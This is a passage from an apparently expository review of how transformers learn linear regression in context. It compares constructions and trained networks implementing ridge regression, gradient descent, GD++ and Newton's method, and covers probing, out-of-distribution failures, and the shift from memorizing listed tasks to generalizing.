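The right-hand side is about 0.0099 at $a=b=0.1$, where the true product is 0.01, but about 0.34 at $a=b=1$, where the true product is 1. The construction therefore shrinks its inputs before multiplying and scales the result back up. The network uses these operations to compute $Px$ and $x\cdot Px$, add 1, divide, correct $P$, and multiply by $x$ and $y$ to get the new weights.

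The trained networks were far too small to follow this recipe literally. Laid out as in the proof, one update needs at least $3d^2+5d+3$ numbers per token position, or 235 for 8-dimensional inputs, but trained networks came close to ridge-like predictions with a hidden size of 16. Each update also takes about a dozen operations in sequence, so even the eight examples that determine an 8-dimensional rule would need around a hundred layers, while the largest trained network had 16 layers.

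Akyürek and colleagues infer that training found more efficient ways to use the hidden state. The networks might pack several numbers into the same dimensions or follow a method that never forms $P$. The proof gives an upper bound on the size a network needs, so a smaller network can succeed without contradicting the theorem, though it cannot be using the construction literally. The gradient-descent construction in the same paper, as written, does not fit either, since it takes up $4d+3=35$ numbers.

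Bai and colleagues construct ridge regression differently. Each attention layer in their network carries out one step of gradient descent on all the examples at once. The number of layers is

$$L=\left\lceil 2\kappa\,\log\frac{B_xB_w}{2\varepsilon}\right\rceil+1,\qquad \kappa=\frac{\beta+\lambda}{\alpha+\lambda}.$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are lower and upper bounds on the eigenvalues of $X^\top X/N$, $N$ is the number of examples, and $\lambda$ is the penalty when the objective averages over examples. $B_x$ bounds the length of any input, $B_w/2$ bounds the length of the ridge solution, and $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed in the prediction. If the allowed error is a thousandth of the largest possible prediction, $\kappa=2$ requires 29 layers and $\kappa=10$ requires 140. A larger penalty lowers $\kappa$. For eigenvalues between 0.01 and 1, $\kappa$ is 100 without a penalty and 10 with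 $\lambda=0.1$. Noisier problems call for a larger penalty, so they need fewer layers.

This network needs only three heads per layer and a hidden size proportional to $d$, but Bai and colleagues replaced the softmax in attention with a simpler function to make the proof work. Their theorem also predicts that every token position in the next-to-last layer holds the approximate ridge weights in a form that a linear map can extract.

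The two proofs describe different internal steps for computing nearly the same function, and a trained network may follow either procedure or neither. Training may also fail to reach the weights that a proof describes. Liu and colleagues treat this as an optimization problem, in which a network may be able to express a precise, general algorithm and still fail to learn it from data.

The network that Hagiwara trained contained the closed-form solution and another mechanism that improved the fit. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) reports a similar result for a network with masked attention. With a penalty that pushes unneeded weights toward zero, training mainly produced the closed-form solution, but part of the trained network remained unexplained.

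### Reading the weights out of the network

To look for intermediate quantities, Akyürek and colleagues trained probes on a network for 4-dimensional problems. The probes were trained to predict two quantities from the textbook formula, $X^\top y$ and the least-squares weights $w$. For each layer and each number of examples, a separate probe took a weighted average of the activations over token positions, with weights that did not depend on the input, and passed it to either a linear map or a small two-layer network.

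The probes could decode $X^\top y$ from around layer 7 and $w$ from around layer 12, which is the order in which the formula computes them. The two-layer probe decoded both more accurately than the linear probe, so the trained network encoded them nonlinearly, whereas both constructions store weights as plain numbers. The probes failed at the input layer, so the targets were not already available in the raw tokens.

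As a control, Akyürek and colleagues trained a transformer on problems in which every coefficient was 1, then gave it contexts with random coefficients. The probes recovered the targets much less accurately from this network, which shows that they do not succeed on the activations of every trained transformer. But the control network could solve its training problems by adding up the entries of the query. Its training did not require it to keep any information about the context's outputs, and a probe cannot recover information that is missing from the activations. The comparison does not establish that the main network computes $w$, since keeping suitable summaries of the context could also produce a gap.

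The probe averages over positions before its nonlinear step, which makes it hard for the probe itself to pair each input with its output and sum the products. But if the averaged activation already held both $X^\top X$ and $X^\top y$, a two-layer probe could approximately solve for $w$, so the $w$ that appears around layer 12 might be partly the probe's own computation.

The probes relied mainly on the position of the latest output and, once there were 4 examples, on all later output positions about equally. A masked transformer computes its activations at those positions without access to the next query, so any weights readable there were available before the query arrived. This hints at a method that works in weight space, which would need the weights by then.

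Still, the network may not use the $w$ that a probe can decode. Researchers could test this by editing the encoded weights. Suppose the context implies $w=(1,1)$, the query is $(2,1)$ and the network predicts 3. If they change the encoded weights to $(2,1)$, a network that uses them should predict 5, and it should still predict 1 for the query $(0,1)$. If the prediction for the query $(2,1)$ stays at 3, the network does not rely on the encoding that the probe found. The nonlinear encoding makes this edit harder, because no simple rule gives the change in activations that corresponds to a change in $w$. Akyürek and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, and they call their probing evidence preliminary.

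Another measurement in the same paper is evidence against an exact weight-space computation. Such a computation would predict $w\cdot x$, which is perfectly linear in the query $x$. With fewer examples than dimensions, the network's predictions were not perfectly linear, though they became more so as examples accumulated. The implied weight vector is therefore only an approximate summary of what the network does in that range, which is also where the Bayesian match is most informative.

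### Prompts outside the training distribution

Garg and colleagues reported that in-context learning of linear functions still worked under some mismatch between training and test data. Later tests showed sharper limits. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2026), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, trained 12-layer transformers on noise-free polynomials of degree 1 to 6, with inputs and coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. At test time they widened only the range of the coefficients. Least squares stays exact because the context still determines the polynomial. The table gives the mean squared error for degree 1, for the transformers and for a kernel method, a version of ridge regression that uses similarities between examples.

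| Coefficient range | Transformer | Transformer trained without final normalization | Kernel ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.000009 | 0.0000044 | 0.000022 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.04 | 0.025 | 0.000094 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.00021 |
| −5 to 5 | 4.29 | 5.11 | 0.00067 |
| −10 to 10 | 27.06 | 35.98 | 0.0023 |

Larger targets account for only part of the increase in error. Always predicting zero, without using the prompt, would give an error of about 44 in the last row, so the transformer had lost most of its advantage over that baseline.

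One cause of this failure is the layer normalization that standard transformers apply just before the output. Naim and colleagues proved that this normalization confines predictions to a fixed range, whatever the context contains. It is not the only cause, because networks trained without it failed in the same way (third column of the table).

A more direct test multiplied every output in the context by the same factor, which should multiply a least-squares or ridge prediction by that factor too. In both kinds of transformer, the predictions grew much more slowly than the outputs. Naim and colleagues also tried rescaling each prompt's outputs to a standard size and undoing the change afterwards. This changed how large the error was but did not remove the failure.

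Attention also narrowed when only the query moved out of range. At nine times the training range, the query's first-layer attention was spread over the equivalent of only 1.8 positions. Flattening the attention did not restore accuracy, either in the trained network or in new networks trained with flatter attention, so narrow attention does not explain the whole failure.

Naim and colleagues argue that a network running a standard regression algorithm would not collapse so abruptly. That is right for an algorithm that works at any scale, but the constructions have limits. Bai and colleagues assume bounded inputs and weights, and the GeLU product of Akyürek and colleagues is accurate only for small numbers. A network that ran gradient descent with such parts could also fail outside the training range. The collapse, like the scaling test of Liu and colleagues, therefore does not rule out an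 implementation that works only near the training data.

The test does not count against the Bayesian description either, because the training prior gave zero probability to coefficients outside −1 to 1. If a slope of 2 generates a noise-free prompt, no rule in the prior fits the examples, so Bayes' rule gives no prediction for the network to match. Under the Gaussian priors that Akyürek and colleagues used, large coefficients are rare but not impossible. Bayes' rule therefore still gives a prediction, and a large error would show that the network only approximates it.

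In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026) saw a milder decline in a two-layer transformer that classified points from two Gaussian clusters with a random common shift. The optimal classifier depends on the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one cluster explains a point than the other. The network's output had a correlation of 0.86 with the true ratio on the training distribution and 0.57 when the shifts were much larger. They conclude that the network learned a local approximation. The network's accuracy was 78.3 percent, compared with 84.6 percent for an ideal classifier that was given the true cluster centers. Some of this gap is unavoidable because the network must estimate the centers from its context, so the gap overstates how far the network is from the Bayesian answer.

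Small, deliberate changes to the context also reveal differences between transformers and least squares. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) describes attacks that alter context examples to steer a prediction. Both methods were vulnerable in qualitatively similar ways, but when the attacks altered input features, those built against least squares transferred better to transformers than those built against transformers did to least squares. The two methods are nearly interchangeable on ordinary random prompts. Their predictions differed most on contexts built to fool the transformer, which has weaknesses that least squares does not share.

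## Gradient descent as the proposed internal algorithm

Akyürek and colleagues could not look for their constructions in their smaller trained networks because the constructions were too large to fit. At about the same time, *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposed a version of gradient descent that needs only one attention layer per step. Researchers can train a single layer on regression problems and compare its weights directly with the proposed ones.

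### One attention layer, one gradient step

The construction removes the softmax from attention, so a head weights each value vector by the raw dot product of a query vector and a key vector. This variant is called linear attention. Each context example occupies one token, which holds the input and the output side by side as $(x_j,y_j)$. The query token is $(x_\star,0)$. The weights do the following:

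- The query vector at each position is that position's input, $x_i$.
- The key vector at each position is also the input, $x_j$.
- The value vector is $(0,-y_j)$, which is zero in the input slot and the negated output in the output slot.
- The head multiplies its result by a fixed step size $\eta$ and adds it to the residual stream.

The output slot at position $i$ therefore changes as follows:

$$y_i\;\leftarrow\; y_i-\eta\sum_j (x_i\cdot x_j)\,y_j .$$

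The gradient of half the summed squared error at $w=0$ is $-\sum_j y_jx_j$, so one step of gradient descent from there gives $w=\eta\sum_j y_jx_j$. Its prediction at $x_i$ is $\eta\sum_j (x_i\cdot x_j)y_j$, which is the quantity the layer subtracts. After the layer, each context token holds its remaining error, $y_i-w\cdot x_i$. The query token, which started at zero, holds $-w\cdot x_\star$, and the output map flips the sign to give $w\cdot x_\star$.

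In the running example, the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ have outputs 1 and 3, and the query is $(2,1)$. The query's dot products with the inputs are 2 and 3, so the weighted sum of the outputs is $2\cdot1+3\cdot3=11$, and a step size of 0.4 gives a prediction of 4.4. The first layer also replaces the context outputs with their errors, −0.6 and 0.2. A second layer with the same weights adds $0.4\,(2\cdot(-0.6)+3\cdot0.2)=-0.24$, bringing the prediction to 4.16. With more layers, the prediction approaches 4, the least-squares answer.

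To reach the ridge answer of 3, a token must store the fitted value separately from the output, because the ridge penalty shrinks the fitted value at each step. This construction stores only the difference between the two. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (Hagiwara, 2025) builds gradient descent for ridge regression from a modified attention layer that adds constant matrices to the queries, keys and values.

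The network in von Oswald and colleagues' construction carries errors and a running prediction, but does not hold the coefficients $w$ at any position. A probe for $w$ could therefore fail on a network that runs gradient descent exactly.

### What a trained layer learned

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on noise-free problems with 10 input dimensions and 10 examples. They compared it with one step of gradient descent, with a step size tuned on 10,000 tasks. On 10,000 new tasks, the two made nearly the same predictions, and those predictions implied nearly the same coefficients.

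They then examined the weights. The layer's behavior depends only on certain products of its weight matrices, so doubling one product and halving another changes nothing. After correcting for this difference in scale, they found that the trained weights visibly matched the construction. They also averaged the trained and constructed weights entry by entry, and the averaged layer had the same loss as both originals.

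Two more tests support the match between the trained layer and a gradient step. On inputs larger than those in training, both degraded in the same way, because a step size tuned for small inputs is too large for big ones. By contrast, the deeper transformers in the studies by Naim and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues failed where a standard algorithm would have kept working. In the second test, von Oswald and colleagues applied the layer repeatedly, although they had trained it for a single use. When they damped the layer's updates and the gradient steps by the same factor of 0.75, the layer's loss fell just as it does under repeated gradient steps.

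### Deeper networks leave plain gradient descent

Networks with several linear attention layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could describe them with a variant they call GD++, in which each layer also changes the inputs:

$$x_j\;\leftarrow\;x_j-\gamma\sum_k (x_j\cdot x_k)\,x_k .$$

This update to the inputs needs no extra head, because the value vector can carry $-\gamma x_j$ in the input slot that the basic construction leaves at zero. It shrinks the inputs most along the directions in which they vary most. An eigenvalue $a$ of $X^\top X$ becomes $a(1-\gamma a)^2$, so eigenvalues of 1 and 0.1 become 0.25 and 0.09 when $\gamma=0.5$. Their ratio, the condition number, drops from 10 to 2.8, and another layer with $\gamma=2$ brings it to 1.03, so later gradient steps progress much faster.

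The evidence from weights is weaker for deeper networks. For a two-layer network that uses the same weights twice, von Oswald and colleagues could still average the trained weights with those of a GD++ construction. For a five-layer network with separate weights for each layer, they tuned a step size and a $\gamma$ per layer, 10 parameters in total, and got almost perfect agreement in predictions. But averaging the weights after the same simple rescaling increased the loss, so the five-layer claim rests on the agreement in predictions.

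They also tested versions closer to a standard transformer. Softmax attention and layer normalization still gave good agreement with gradient descent, though worse than linear attention did. When inputs and outputs arrived as separate tokens, a two-layer network matched only one gradient step. Its first layer became sensitive to the next token before the network's performance jumped, which suggests that this layer copies each output next to its input so that the second layer can take the gradient step. With feed-forward layers, the account also applied to sine waves, where attention behaved like a gradient step on a linear model of learned features.

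### The best possible single layer

Three papers from 2023 explain why training would find a gradient step. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma) proves that one step is the best a single linear attention layer can do when the inputs are standard Gaussian. *Transformers Learn to Implement Preconditioned Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues) proves that the global minimum of the training loss is one preconditioned step, in which a fixed matrix multiplies the gradient. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett) shows that an idealized form of the training process leads a simplified transformer to learn linear functions in context.

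For standard Gaussian inputs, the best step size has a simple formula. By symmetry, the fixed matrix must be a multiple of the identity. Minimizing the expected squared error over that multiple, for $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, gives

$$\eta=\frac{1}{n+d+1+\lambda},\qquad \frac{\text{error with this step}}{\text{error of always predicting zero}}=\frac{d+1+\lambda}{n+d+1+\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the noise variance divided by the prior variance, as in ridge regression, and the errors leave out the noise in the query's own output. Noise therefore only makes the step smaller. With 10 dimensions and 10 noise-free examples, the best single layer still has 52 percent of the error of always predicting zero, while least squares has none.

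The formula also predicts a distinctive failure on contexts longer than those used in training, because the best step depends on the number of examples but a trained layer's step is fixed. A layer trained on 10 examples has a step of 1/21. With 20 examples, its error is 50 percent of the zero-prediction error, compared with 35 percent for the best step. With 40 examples, its error is 182 percent of the zero-prediction error, so the layer would do better to ignore the context. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024) raises the same problem as an objection to the construction, which gives the network no information about how many examples the prompt contains.

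### Why one layer cannot do ridge regression

A single linear attention layer predicts

$$\hat y=x_\star^\top\,\Gamma\,X^\top y,$$

where training fixes the matrix $\Gamma$ and every prompt gets the same one. Ridge regression uses $(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}$ in its place, which changes with the context.

The running example and a context with inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and outputs 4 and 3 both have $X^\top y=(4,3)$. With $\lambda=1$ and the query $(2,1)$, ridge regression predicts 3 for the running example and 5.5 for the new context, but the layer gives both the same answer, whatever $\Gamma$ is. Extra heads don't help, since their matrices add up to another fixed matrix. Letting the keys use outputs or the values use inputs doesn't help either, because it adds only terms that stay the same when all the outputs change sign, whereas a ridge prediction changes sign with them.

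Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger is Safer*, nevertheless state that a trained single-layer linear transformer performs "exactly ridge regression". Their proof starts from the result that one layer takes one gradient step on the ridge objective, then concludes that the layer computes the minimum because ridge regression minimizes this objective. But one step toward a minimum generally does not reach it, and the two prompts above are a counterexample. The paper's check with the Lean proof assistant covers only derivations in the subsections after this lemma.

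The claim is a good approximation when the context is long and the inputs vary equally in all directions, because $X^\top X$ is then close to $nI$ and the ridge matrix is close to $I/(n+\lambda)$. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 examples, the layer's best fixed step differs from $1/(n+\lambda)$ by about 1 percent. Zhang and colleagues derive their robustness bound from the sensitivity of the ridge predictor, so applying it to a one-layer transformer would need a separate argument when contexts are as short as the 10 and 20 examples in their first experiment.

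Several layers can approximate the inverse, which one layer cannot do. The second layer works on data that the first has already changed using $X^\top X$, and repeated multiplication builds the approximation as a polynomial in $X^\top X$.

### Newton's method as a rival

Fu and colleagues argue from the networks' layer-by-layer predictions that deeper networks resemble the iterative Newton method rather than gradient descent. The error fell across layers at about the same rate as in Newton's method, with each middle layer matching roughly three Newton iterations. They also proved that a transformer can carry out Newton's method with about one layer per iteration.

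Plain gradient descent at one step per layer is too slow to fit the measured error curve, but GD++ is fast enough. In each algorithm, the fraction of error left along a direction is a polynomial in that direction's eigenvalue, and a higher degree allows the error to fall faster. The degree is 5 after five plain gradient steps, 32 after five Newton iterations, and $1+3+9+27+81=121$ after five layers of GD++. The degree grows so quickly in GD++ because each layer also transforms the inputs, which triples the degree of the eigenvalues that the next layer works with. A measured error curve can therefore exclude algorithms that are too slow, but several fast ones can fit it.

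Newton's method keeps an estimate of the inverse matrix and uses the context outputs only at the end, to compute $X^\top y$, whereas GD++ keeps no inverse and turns the outputs into errors along the way. If a researcher raised one context output halfway through the network, a network running Newton's method would respond as if the output had been higher from the start. A network running GD++ would respond only through the corrections made by the remaining layers.

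### Closed forms that training only partly finds

Hagiwara's two-layer networks offer a third candidate, the closed-form solution for fitting a line, in which layer normalization divides by the variance of the inputs, $V$. If a trained network divides by $V$ in the way he built, the factor by which its second layer normalizes the query position should follow $1/V$ across prompts. In the version where attention includes the query, the correlation was above 0.9 in only 2 of 10 training runs. It was 0.51 in the run with the lowest error and 0.10 in the run with the third-lowest, so some networks evidently solve the problem accurately by another method.

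Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, repeated the test with a mask that keeps the query out of the averages over the context. The correlation again exceeded 0.9 in 2 of 10 runs, but this time one of those two runs had the lowest error. He fitted that run's output with a weighted sum of the terms in the least-squares formula and several other terms. The coefficients on the formula's three terms were within 0.3 percent of their correct values, and the other coefficients were close to zero.

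The match was less close inside the network. Hagiwara's construction produces the whole answer at the query's position. In the trained network, that position supplied the slope and the context positions supplied much of the constant. Both contributions also contained terms that are not in the formula, such as the average output divided by $V$, with coefficients of 0.72 and −0.72 that cancel in the sum. These differences cannot be seen from the output alone.

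Accuracy again does not show whether the network uses division or gradient descent. The trained network had an error of 0.000058, and four steps of gradient descent with a well-chosen step size reached 0.000061. Hagiwara argues that two layers are too few for four steps, since his gradient-descent construction uses three layers for two steps. This makes gradient descent unlikely in this network but does not rule it out, because a construction shows only how many layers are enough, and one with fewer layers might exist.

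### Language models: gradient descent on which weights?

In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai and colleagues (2022) claimed that pretrained language models learn in context by implicitly fine-tuning themselves. They start from a formal similarity between gradient descent and attention. When gradient descent trains a linear layer, the change in its weights is a sum of products, each an error signal $g_i$ times an input $x_i$. Applied to a new input $q$, that change contributes $\sum_i g_i\,(x_i\cdot q)$, which has the same form as linear attention with the inputs as keys and the error signals as values. The claim also requires a language model's value vectors to be error signals, and the formula does not show that they are.

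A similar identity holds for any network at all. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extending earlier work, proved that the effect of a context on a transformer block equals a change in the weights and biases of its feed-forward layer. Let $f$ be the input to that layer without the context and $g$ the input with it. The weight matrix $W$ then changes by

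$$\Delta W=\frac{W(g-f)f^\top}{\lVert f\rVert^2},$$

since $(W+\Delta W)f=Wg$. They confirmed the identity on a five-layer transformer trained on linear regression. But the algebra works for random weights too, and $\Delta W$ depends on the query as well as on the examples. A context can always be rewritten as a change of weights, so the possibility of doing so does not show that the network is reducing a loss.

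Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, point out that "gradient descent" refers to two different things in this debate. Von Oswald and colleagues mean steps on a small linear model that exists only in the activations, while Dai and colleagues mean steps on the language model's own weights. Evidence for or against one does not carry over to the other.

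Dai and colleagues also supported their account with an experiment comparing how the same examples changed the attention layers' outputs when placed in the prompt and when used for fine-tuning. Deutch and colleagues found a flaw in the similarity measure, which rescales the output vectors before subtracting the original one. As a result, two unrelated random changes can score 0.25. Without the rescaling, the average similarity over six datasets fell from 0.187 to 0.102 in a model with 1.3 billion weights.

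They also ran the comparison on a model with random weights, which cannot learn in context. The table gives the similarity between in-context learning and fine-tuning, measured on the changes in attention outputs and attention scores.

| Dataset | Outputs, trained | Outputs, random weights | Scores, trained | Scores, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (sentiment) | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
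| SST5 (sentiment) | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR (film reviews) | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj (subjectivity) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB (inference) | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

For attention outputs, the random model matched or beat the trained one on four of the five datasets, so similarity on this measure is no evidence of learned gradient descent. The attention scores weaken Dai and colleagues' claim less, because the trained model was clearly ahead on SST5 and Subj.

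Deutch and colleagues also noted that a layer's output in a forward pass can depend only on the layers below it, whereas a fine-tuning update depends on error signals from the layers above. They designed a variant of fine-tuning that trains each layer only on its own prediction of the next token. It raised the average similarity from 0.102 to 0.167 for outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for scores. These values are still low, and they could not rule out that the improvement came from side effects such as larger updates.

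Shen and colleagues compared the outputs of LLaMa-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, after prompting and after fine-tuning. They gave the model between 1 and 8 examples from four text-classification datasets, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. In most settings, the prompted model was more accurate and improved faster with more examples. The ten most likely next tokens also overlapped less between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the examples in different orders. Fine-tuning reached accuracies between 36 and 49 percent with 8 examples and needed 512 examples to reach 65 to 75 percent.

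These results are evidence against the claim that prompting is equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning. They are weaker evidence against an implicit algorithm that takes a few small steps, because Shen and colleagues trained for 200 passes over the examples so that fine-tuning would converge, and they note that fine-tuning tends to overfit so few examples. In another test, they fine-tuned only the value matrix of a single layer, to imitate a small model inside the large one. The results again differed from those of prompting, but the researchers could not test every other place where such a model might be.

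Shen and colleagues' other main argument is that gradient descent on all the examples at once gives the same result in any order, while a language model's answer changes with the order of the examples in its prompt. Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent on one example after another also depends on order, and that Dai and colleagues used this version. But Shen and colleagues had also measured one-at-a-time versions, and prompting was still considerably more sensitive to order. This rules out the simplest form of the hypothesis, but not the multi-layer attention construction in a masked network, where each context token can attend only to earlier ones, so the errors computed there depend on order.

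Shen and colleagues also object that the constructed query and key matrices are more than 99.99 percent zeros, unlike those of LLaMa. This argument is weak because rotating the residual stream's coordinates fills in the zeros without changing the computation, so a network could run the same algorithm with dense weights.

### Which claims rest on inspected weights

Researchers have evidence from the weights only for the smallest networks. For the others, they compared outputs, or internal quantities that several algorithms could produce.

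| Claim | What researchers compared |
|---|---|
| One linear attention layer takes one gradient step | Trained and constructed weights, plus proofs about the best weights |
| A two-layer linear network with shared weights runs GD++ | Trained and constructed weights, plus predictions |
| A five-layer linear network runs GD++ | Predictions and the coefficients they imply; averaging the weights failed |
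| Deeper transformers run Newton's method | Predictions read out of each layer |
| A two-layer network fits a line by division | One internal scale factor and fitted output terms, with a strong match in 2 of 10 runs |
| Language models fine-tune themselves implicitly | Changes in attention, on which random weights often score as well |
| Language models do not learn by gradient descent | Accuracy, likely next tokens and sensitivity to order |

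## Training on a limited set of tasks: one network, two Bayesian descriptions

In most of the regression experiments so far, the training program drew a new linear rule from a Gaussian distribution for every sequence. That Gaussian was the prior, and large transformers made predictions close to those of ridge regression. If the program instead draws a list of rules once and builds every training sequence from a rule on that list, there are two candidate priors, the list and the Gaussian that produced it, and they lead to different predictions.

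Suppose the list of training slopes contains only −3 and 2, and the noise has variance 0.25. The context is a single example with input 1 and output 1, and the query is also 1. A slope of −3 would miss the example by eight standard deviations, so a Bayesian reasoner with the list as its prior chooses the slope 2 and predicts 2. Ridge regression with a standard Gaussian prior predicts $1/(1+0.25)=0.8$. After nine more examples with input 1 and output 1, ridge regression predicts 0.98, while the list-based prediction is still 2 because 2 is the closest slope on the list.

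The memorizing predictor is the Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only the training tasks. The generalizing predictor uses the whole distribution those tasks were drawn from as its prior, and for Gaussian linear rules it is ridge regression.

### From the list to ridge regression

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on lists of $M$ rules with 8 input dimensions, up to 16 examples per context and a noise variance of 0.25. Their main network had 8 layers and a hidden size of 128. For this problem, the memorizing predictor averages the rules on the list,

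$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w_i,\qquad p_i\propto \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j-w_i\cdot x_j)^2\Bigr),$$

so a rule counts for more when it fits the context better. They tested each network on rules from its list and on new rules from the Gaussian.

With up to about 64 rules, the networks matched the memorizing predictor and were accurate on the listed rules but poor on new ones. With longer lists, their error on new rules fell well below the memorizing predictor's and approached that of ridge regression.

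Raventós and colleagues then kept the list fixed and trained on more sequences per rule. For lists of up to $2^{14}$ (16,384) rules, the extra sequences pushed the network toward memorizing the rules, as one would expect. From $2^{15}$ rules upward, they brought its predictions closer to ridge regression, on new rules as well as on the list. The threshold was the same whether the extra sequences came from larger batches or from longer training.

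The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of input dimensions doubled, from about $2^{14}$ at 8 dimensions to $2^{16}$ at 32. A stronger penalty on large weights lowered it. In a smaller network, extra depth or width raised it.

### What "non-Bayesian" means here

For any finite list, the memorizing predictor has the lowest possible training loss. Above the threshold, the networks had a higher training loss but did much better on new rules. Raventós and colleagues call this behavior non-Bayesian because it departs from the Bayesian answer for the distribution the networks trained on. The same predictions are close to the Bayesian answer for the Gaussian prior, so whether they count as Bayesian depends on the prior. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, by Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, makes this point and argues that one should ask under which assumptions in-context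 learning is Bayesian.

A simpler explanation is that the network might memorize the list imprecisely, since a blurred list looks more like a Gaussian. To test this, Raventós and colleagues replaced each rule in the memorizing predictor with a small Gaussian cloud, choosing the width that worked best on new rules. The transformer still outperformed this blurred predictor on new rules. The test used only round clouds of one common width, so it does not exclude every kind of imprecise memory. Lack of storage is not an obvious cause either, since a list of $2^{15}$ rules contains 262,144 numbers, about a sixth of the number of weights in the 8-layer network.

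They also compared the networks' weights. If two trained networks lie in the same basin of the loss, the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights. Networks trained on long lists of rules shared a basin with a network trained on unlimited rules, but the loss rose a lot between that network and those trained on fewer than $2^{13}$ rules. This suggests that the ridge-like networks solve the problem in much the same way as networks trained on unlimited rules, though it does not show how.

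### Ridge-like first, specialized later

The predictor a network resembles depends on the length of the list, and it can also change during training. Panwar and colleagues had noticed that error on new rules sometimes falls and then rises again. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studied this in two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights. By the end of training, networks trained on up to 128 rules behaved like the memorizing predictor, and those trained on 362 or more behaved like ridge regression. Between 16 and 128 rules, the error on new rules first dropped toward that of ridge regression and then climbed to that of the memorizing predictor.

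To follow the whole path, Carroll and colleagues represented each saved checkpoint by its predictions on the same 512 sequences, 16 per sequence, for a total of 8,192 numbers. They pooled the checkpoints of all the networks and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the checkpoints vary most. The second direction separated ridge regression from the memorizing predictors, although the researchers had left both out of the analysis. Networks trained on very short task lists moved straight to the memorizing predictor. With longer lists, the paths bent further toward ridge regression before turning away, and above the threshold they ended at ridge regression.

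The map captures 27.5 percent of the variation in the predictions, so it leaves out most of the differences between checkpoints. Carroll and colleagues also measured the networks' distances to the two predictors directly, and the results confirmed which predictor each network ended near. But they measured these distances on sequences generated from a training rule, and they caution that the networks may not follow either ideal predictor on all inputs.

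Their explanation is a trade-off between loss and complexity, which they borrow from a theory of Bayesian inference over a network's weights. Let $\ell$ be the loss of a solution and $\lambda$ its complexity. After $n$ training samples, the log-odds of the memorizing solution against ridge regression are approximately

$$n\,(\ell_{\text{ridge}}-\ell_{\text{mem}})-(\lambda_{\text{mem}}-\lambda_{\text{ridge}})\log n .$$

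The first term grows faster than the second, so a simpler but less accurate solution is favored only early in training. If the gap in loss is 0.01 and the gap in complexity is 10, the more accurate solution becomes favored after about 9,100 samples. Longer lists make the two predictors more alike, which narrows the loss gap and delays the switch. With a loss gap of 0.001 and the same complexity gap, it happens after about 117,000 samples.

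Carroll and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ by randomly perturbing the trained weights and measuring how much the loss increased. A solution counts as simple if many perturbations barely raise the loss. The memorizing networks became more complex as the list of rules grew. They overtook the ridge-like networks in complexity at about the list length where networks began to approach ridge regression before memorizing, as the account requires. But the estimate stopped growing above 32 rules, which may mean that these networks only partly reached the memorizing predictor.

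The theory also implies that networks should always stop using ridge regression eventually, but in these experiments the networks above the threshold never did. Possible reasons include limited capacity, insufficient training, and a difference between Bayesian inference and gradient-based training. Carroll and colleagues could not determine which of these explained the result.

### A formula for the weight between the two predictors

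Wurgaft and colleagues used the trade-off to make a quantitative prediction. They trained transformers on three families of tasks, with 4 to 4,096 tasks in the training set.

- In the urn family, a task is an urn with fixed proportions of several types of ball, and the network predicts the next draw. The memorizing predictor weighs the training urns by how well they explain the draws so far. The generalizing predictor counts the draws and adds one to each count.
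- Linear regression follows the design of Raventós and colleagues.
- In the classification family, the network sees noisy items with binary labels and must label another noisy copy of one of them. The memorizing predictor ignores the context and recalls the labels of the training items. The generalizing predictor copies labels from similar items in the context.

For each network they computed a relative distance,

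$$d_{\text{rel}}=\frac12\left(\frac{d(h,G)-d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}+1\right),$$

where $h$, $G$ and $M$ stand for the predictions of the network, the generalizing predictor and the memorizing predictor. It is 0 for a network that matches $G$ and 1 for a network that matches $M$. All three families showed the same pattern. Larger training sets moved networks toward $G$, and at intermediate sizes longer training moved them from $G$ toward $M$.

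Their model of the network's prediction is a weighted average, $\sigma(\eta)\,M+(1-\sigma(\eta))\,G$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function that converts log-odds into a probability. With $\eta=0$ the two predictors count equally, and with $\eta=2$ the memorizing predictor has a weight of 0.88. After $N$ training steps on $D$ tasks, the log-odds are

$$\eta(N,D)=\underbrace{\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)}_{\text{loss}}-\underbrace{\log 2\,\bigl(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\bigr)}_{\text{complexity}} .$$

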